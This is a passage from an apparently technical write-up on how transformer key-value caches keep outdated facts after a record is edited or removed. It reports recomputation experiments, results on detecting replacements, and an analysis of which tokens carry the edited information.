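| Qwen3-32B | the present | 84.2 | 95.7 | 82.5 |
| | the past | 82.3 | 44.8 | 82.2 |

Moving the states made little difference, but recomputing them at their original positions lowered accuracy on questions about the past by 20 to 41 percentage points. The model cannot attend to the old record in any column, so the later tokens must have stored the link between Abe Sapien and Mike Mignola while the record was visible. In 520 of the 600 cases, the old answer was still in the remaining text, and these cases account for almost all the losses from removing the record and recomputing. The model could still attend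 to "Dark Horse Comics" but no longer had the link that identified it as the answer.

Many of the old facts are true, so a model might also recall them from its weights. This can't explain the difference, because the weights are the same in every column. Keeping the later states also helped on questions the models answered wrongly without the text.

These results, from a larger test with a different method, support Li's claim that later tokens store relations the model has computed. In the two Qwen models, recomputation also improved answers about the present by 7 and 12 points, so states that preserve an old relation can interfere with a new one.

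### Keys match related records, but values miss replacements

An automatic system would first have to recognise that one record replaces another. Zhou and colleagues tested whether simple comparisons of cached vectors are enough, using 1,200 pairs of records that the models processed separately. Similarity between keys identified records about the same subject and attribute in 20 of 22 model variants, but the distance between values did no better than chance at identifying replacements. Its AUC, the probability that a real replacement scores higher than another pair, was 0.454 to 0.493, where guessing gives 0.5.

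This may be because attention uses keys to find tokens, so records about the same thing should have similar keys. A large distance between values shows only that the contents differ. "Duration = 18" can differ from "Duration = 12" because the duration has changed or because the second record concerns another job. To tell these cases apart, the model has to relate the two records to each other.

A trained classifier reached an AUC of 0.862 with Qwen3.8-27B when the model had read both records together, but only 0.514 when it had read them separately. The cache therefore contains the information, but a fixed distance measure doesn't recover it. Recognising replacements doesn't guarantee a good edit. In 14 comparisons on natural text, hiding the passages that a text-based detector selected had no clear advantage over hiding random passages at the same rate.

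### Three answers for the edited token

The edited token's keys and values probably change most. This is certain in the first layer if the number of tokens stays the same, because no other key or value changes there. In higher layers, a later token could change more if the edit reverses a conclusion stored there, since "Seattle" and "Paris" are both cities and may have similar states. None of these experiments compares the edited token with all the tokens after it. Among the later tokens, those nearest the edit change most on average.

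If the edit target is the new object o*, the edited token, now "Paris", is also the token most similar to it in the early layers. Ortu and colleagues found that the stated object was usually the top logit-lens token at its own position after the first attention layer. This is partly because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them. By the last layer, the final token of the prompt is the better match if the model gives the new answer. Similarity between attention keys, by contrast, mainly reflects what a record is about and can also be high for the outdated record.

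Which token most affects the answer depends on the question. If someone asks for the city, the model can read "Paris" largely from the edited token, although other tokens may relay some of the information. If the passage later says that visitors to European landmarks need euros, the model may already have combined that rule with the original "Seattle" and stored the result in later tokens. A question about currency could then get the old answer even though "Paris" is in the cache, unless the model redoes the inference from the edited token or recomputes the tokens after it.
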